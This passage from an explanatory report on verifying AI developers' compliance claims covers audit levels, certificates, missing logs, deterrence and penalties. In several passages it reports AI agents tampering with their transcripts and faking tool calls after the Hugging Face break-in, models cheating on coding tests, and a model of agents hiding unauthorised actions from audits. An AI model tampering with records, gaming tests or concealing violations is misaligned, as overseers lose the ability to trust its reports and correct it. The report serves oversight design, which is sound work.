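| Random sample of jobs | Operator's job log | Operator's signing key | Head of the computing team |
| Rerun of logged jobs | Operator's job log and recorded traffic | Verifier's recording device | Head of the computing team, who supplies the code |
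| Attested total of GPU-hours | Operator's job log | Chip maker's key | Head of the computing team |
| Chip count | Chip makers' delivery records | None | Staff at the chip makers |

The verifier then supposes that one item is false and counts the checks that would still catch the violation. If the job log omits a building, the first three checks pass. Only the chip count can reveal the omission, and only if the number of missing chips exceeds the count's margin of error.

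AI auditors can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a company whose internal auditors use a second AI agent to recheck the first agent's work. Both agents run on the same family of models and read the same logs. The paper gives this arrangement the lowest grade for independence, the same grade it gives an agent that reports on itself. Agents from different vendors with separate tools make nearly independent errors, but they still need logs that the operator can't secretly rewrite.

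METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a shared weakness of this kind. Hall and Thompson (2026) explain in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators used AI to read them. The investigators had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise their limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The company under investigation therefore controlled how fast they could read the evidence. There is no sign that OpenAI abused this control, but a verifier that suspects an operator of lying should bring its own computing power.

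### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call their cost figures very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | What the auditor assumes about the operator | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Questions to the model, written statements, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Its statements are largely true | Already |
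| 2 (moderate) | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Months; $1 million or more | It is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | All models, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee, continuous monitoring | Years; several million dollars a year | It has not compromised the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | All of this, plus attested hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | It will cheat wherever it can | Perhaps late 2027 |

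A level 2 audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked test results. It also compares the audited model with the deployed one, which helps with Claim A. It can't detect a hidden training run or sophisticated fraud. Level 3 should catch most concealment, but a determined operator might still defeat it by tampering with the monitoring or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

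Level 4 is the only level designed for a malicious operator. It requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies, laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering, rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared computing, and red teams that attack the verification methods themselves. Much of this does not exist yet. Owners can extract signing keys from the chips they control, nobody has built a rerun cluster that both sides can secure, and there are too few qualified auditors to form several separate teams. The late 2027 estimate also depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026.

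Even level 4 could not detect an unknown flaw in a long-used cryptographic algorithm. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that this exception matters in practice.

### What a certificate may say, and for how long

A certificate should state its level and what the auditor assumed. For Claim B, suitable wording might be:

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | "The company reports a share of 18%. We did not test this figure." |
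| 2 | "We checked 150 jobs from the company's log and found none mislabelled. If the log is complete, the share was probably between 18% and 20%." |
| 3 | "We monitored all known data centres and accounted for the company's chips. The share was at most 20%, provided that our monitoring worked." |
| 4 | "The share was at most 20%, even allowing for attempts to evade our checks." |

The level 2 range allows for 2% of GPU-hours being mislabelled, which 150 draws would miss only about 5% of the time.

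Brundage and colleagues also want the report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Companies could publish a shorter version, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about a company's best-known model can mislead readers who take it to cover the whole company, which may use many other models internally. A certificate for Claim A should therefore give the hash of the file and name the services it covers.

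Certificates should lapse when the facts behind them change. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", which automatically flags or downgrades a certificate after a material change, such as a new model version or safety setting. A fixed expiry date is a cruder substitute. If an operator changes its model at random times, once every 60 days on average, a certificate has a 79% chance of still describing the current model after two weeks, but only a 22% chance after 90 days. Nagaraj (2026) argues in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* that validating a model once is inadequate if it keeps updating its own weights while in use. A certificate tied to such a model's hash would lapse at the first update.

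A certificate for Claim B covers two particular weeks, so it can't go out of date, but the auditor may later learn that it was wrong. The auditor should revoke it on discovering a forged record, a stolen key or an undisclosed payment from the operator to a member of the audit team. The list of shared weaknesses then shows which other certificates relied on the same record, key or person and need to be reviewed. Customers also need to be told about the revocation. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that shows each company's auditor and latest results.

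### Missing logs, broken machines and disputed matches

Many checks end without a clear result, so the auditor needs three possible findings: confirmed, unconfirmed and false. An operator should lose its certificate if its claim is unconfirmed, though that finding is not evidence that the operator lied.

When log entries are missing, the auditor can often avoid the question of motive by assuming the worst. Suppose the log assigns 17.5% of GPU-hours to capabilities work and 79.5% to other work, and the entries for the other 3% are missing. If the existing labels are right, the true share of capabilities work is between 17.5% and 20.5%, so Claim B is unconfirmed. If only 2% were missing, that share could be at most 19.5%, and the auditor could confirm the claim without recovering the entries.

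Gaps in a log can have innocent causes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, notes that privacy law may require a company to erase personal data. Its system does this by destroying the key that decrypts the entry, so an auditor can still see that an entry existed. The operator should be able to produce the deletion request. A log that stops early is more suspicious, because someone who has taken over the machine can cut off the end. Only copies stored elsewhere will reveal the cut.

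AI agents may also have falsified a record without the operator's knowledge. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), METR found that at least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. An operator can use this possibility as an excuse, so it should lose its certificate whether a person or an agent altered the record. A penalty for lying should require evidence that people at the operator knew.

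When machines fail, the auditor can compare the number of failures with the usual rate. If each of 100 sensors has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, one failure that week is normal. Five or more failures in the same week would happen by chance only about once in 300 weeks, so they justify an inspection, especially if the failed sensors are all in one building.

A match is disputed when a rerun gives a different answer and the operator blames rounding. The two sides should agree on the tolerance before the first rerun, and on a third cluster for a second attempt. If the auditor sets the tolerance after seeing the mismatch, each side will argue for the number that suits it.

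### When obstruction should count against the operator

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. They want arbitrators to settle disagreements over whether a refusal is justified.

A refusal is stronger evidence of malice when fewer honest operators would refuse the same request. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of being malicious, and the auditor asks for every email its staff sent that year. If 30% of honest operators and 60% of malicious ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a refusal raises the probability of malice only to 18%. Suppose the auditor instead asks to spend an hour in one server room with an escort. If 1% of honest operators and 40% of malicious ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability to about 82%. Auditors can make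 refusals more informative by asking for less and offering ways to protect secrets, so that honest operators have little reason to refuse.

False alarms limit how strict the rule can be. Suppose an honest operator is checked every two weeks and has a 1% chance of an innocent problem, such as a lost log or a locked room, at each check. About 23% of honest operators would have at least one such problem in a year, but fewer than 3% would have two or more. Treating the first problem as proof of guilt would punish many honest operators, while ignoring it would let a malicious operator evade one check a year without penalty. Withdrawing the certificate until the operator passes a repeat check avoids both outcomes.

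This works only if losing the certificate harms the operator. An operator that exceeds the limit will refuse inspectors access if being caught brings a large fine and refusing brings none. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act deals with this by setting the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving regulators misleading information, and refusing them access to a model.

### Deterrence

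Suppose a violation is worth 100 to the operator and the penalty is 400. An operator that cares only about the average outcome will comply if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

so detection has to exceed 25%. (This assumes that the operator keeps the gain when caught. If it has to give the gain back as well, 20% is enough.) If the operator can halve its chance of detection by hiding the violation, the checks must be good enough to catch 50% of open violations.

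Concealment has a cost too, since someone has to falsify records and keep staff quiet. If it costs 20, the operator's average profit is:

| Chance of detecting an open violation | Profit from an open violation | Profit from a concealed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 70 |
| 15% | 40 | 50 |
| 30% | -20 | 20 |
| 45% | -80 | -10 |

With few audits, the operator breaks the rule openly. As audits increase, it starts to hide the violation, and it complies only when the chance of detection exceeds 40%. If concealment cost 50 or more, hiding the violation would never be worthwhile, and a 25% chance of detection would again be enough to make the operator comply. A verifier can therefore gain as much by making records harder to falsify as by auditing more often.

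The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden reached a similar conclusion about AI agents in an October working paper, described by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work, and the agent can take an unauthorised action and put effort into hiding it. More audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules hide their violations more thoroughly. So if auditors find fewer violations, that doesn't prove that agents committed fewer.

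In the model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not know before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can set a large enough penalty. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, a larger penalty cannot guarantee detection. Gans and Holden therefore discuss making concealment harder, reducing the benefit of violations, and giving credit to an agent that stops or discloses a problem. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also models how safety penalties can favour concealed misbehaviour.

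These are theoretical results about AI agents, and only part of the argument applies to companies. A verifier can meet the first two conditions by storing hashes outside the company and drawing its samples late. The third is harder to meet because the law limits fines and a company can't pay more than it owns, whereas a developer can put any penalty in an agent's objective.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested deterrence on real models by giving them coding tasks they could pass by cheating. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models registered for the test. A sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. An operator whose agents do much of its work should therefore at least state the rule in their instructions, which takes almost no effort.

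### What false compliance statements have cost

American government contractors often have to confirm that they meet cybersecurity requirements. If a contractor confirms this falsely, the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act, which also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In November 2026, Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million to settle the department's allegations that the company did not adequately control access to protected information under contracts involving NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026) summarises the department's announcement. The alleged failures lasted from January 2018 to August 2025, so the payment comes to about $650,000 for each year. A former employee who sued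 receives $850,000 of it. The settlement does not establish that the company was liable.

Other settlements are of a similar size. The aerospace firm ILC agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*). Raytheon and Nightwing settled for $8.4 million (Justice Department, *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M to Resolve False Claims*), and Honeywell Aerospace settled for over $2 million (Justice Department, 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*). In the case closest to a false Claim B, a contractor paid $4.6 million over allegations that included submitting false compliance scores (Mayer Brown, 2026).

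Few announcements state how much the company gained, but an older one from New York does. *A.G. Schneiderman Announces $341,000 Settlement With Johnson Controls For Forged Training Certificates* describes how an employee forged certificates in bids for state maintenance contracts. The company reported the forgery itself, admitted wrongdoing, returned $299,000 in profit and paid $42,000 in penalties. Leniency towards a company that comes forward is sensible because it encourages others to do so. But if companies that hid a forgery paid the same amount when caught, the payment would deter them only if the chance of detection exceeded 88%.

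A frontier developer could gain far more. Suppose that breaking the 20% limit lets it release its next model a month early and earn an extra $1 billion. A $13 million payment, 1.3% of the gain, would not deter it even if detection were certain. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, which deters a $1 billion violation only if the chance of detection exceeds 67%.

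Regulators could instead take away computing time, which doesn't require them to estimate how much being first is worth. In the earlier example, the developer has about 99 million chip-hours every two weeks. If it uses 30% for capabilities work instead of 20%, it gains 9.9 million chip-hours. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than four times that amount to deter it, or about four weeks with no capabilities work. The penalty deters less if the developer expects the extra work to give it a lasting lead.

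Personal penalties can also help, because an executive who signs a false statement doesn't collect the whole $1 billion but could face prison or a ban from running a company.

### When the operator is a state

No court can make a powerful state pay a fine, so the other parties have to respond themselves. They can stop selling it chips, impose trade sanctions or suspend their own side of the agreement. For example, if two states have each promised to keep capabilities work below 20%, one could raise its limit to 30% until the other admits inspectors. This removes the violator's advantage, but it also gives up part of the slowdown that both wanted. The parties could also deter cheating by delivering benefits in instalments, such as a shipment of chips after each successful inspection.

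Early detection matters more than the size of the sanction, because a violator gains mainly from the time before others respond. In the earlier chip count, 6,000 hidden chips needed about eight months to complete a banned training run. If a verifier finds them after three months, its partners have five months to demand an inspection and, if the state refuses, prepare a response before the run finishes. After that, they can only punish the violation.

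False alarms are also more dangerous between states, since a mistaken accusation could end the agreement. The parties can agree on steps in advance: a private request for an explanation, a joint technical review, an inspection at short notice, and only then a suspension. Each step needs a deadline, or a cheating state can use the procedure to gain time. A state may also withdraw rather than admit inspectors, as North Korea announced it would in 1993 when it gave notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens if a member leaves while an inspection request is open, and the other members should be ready to treat that withdrawal as a failed check.
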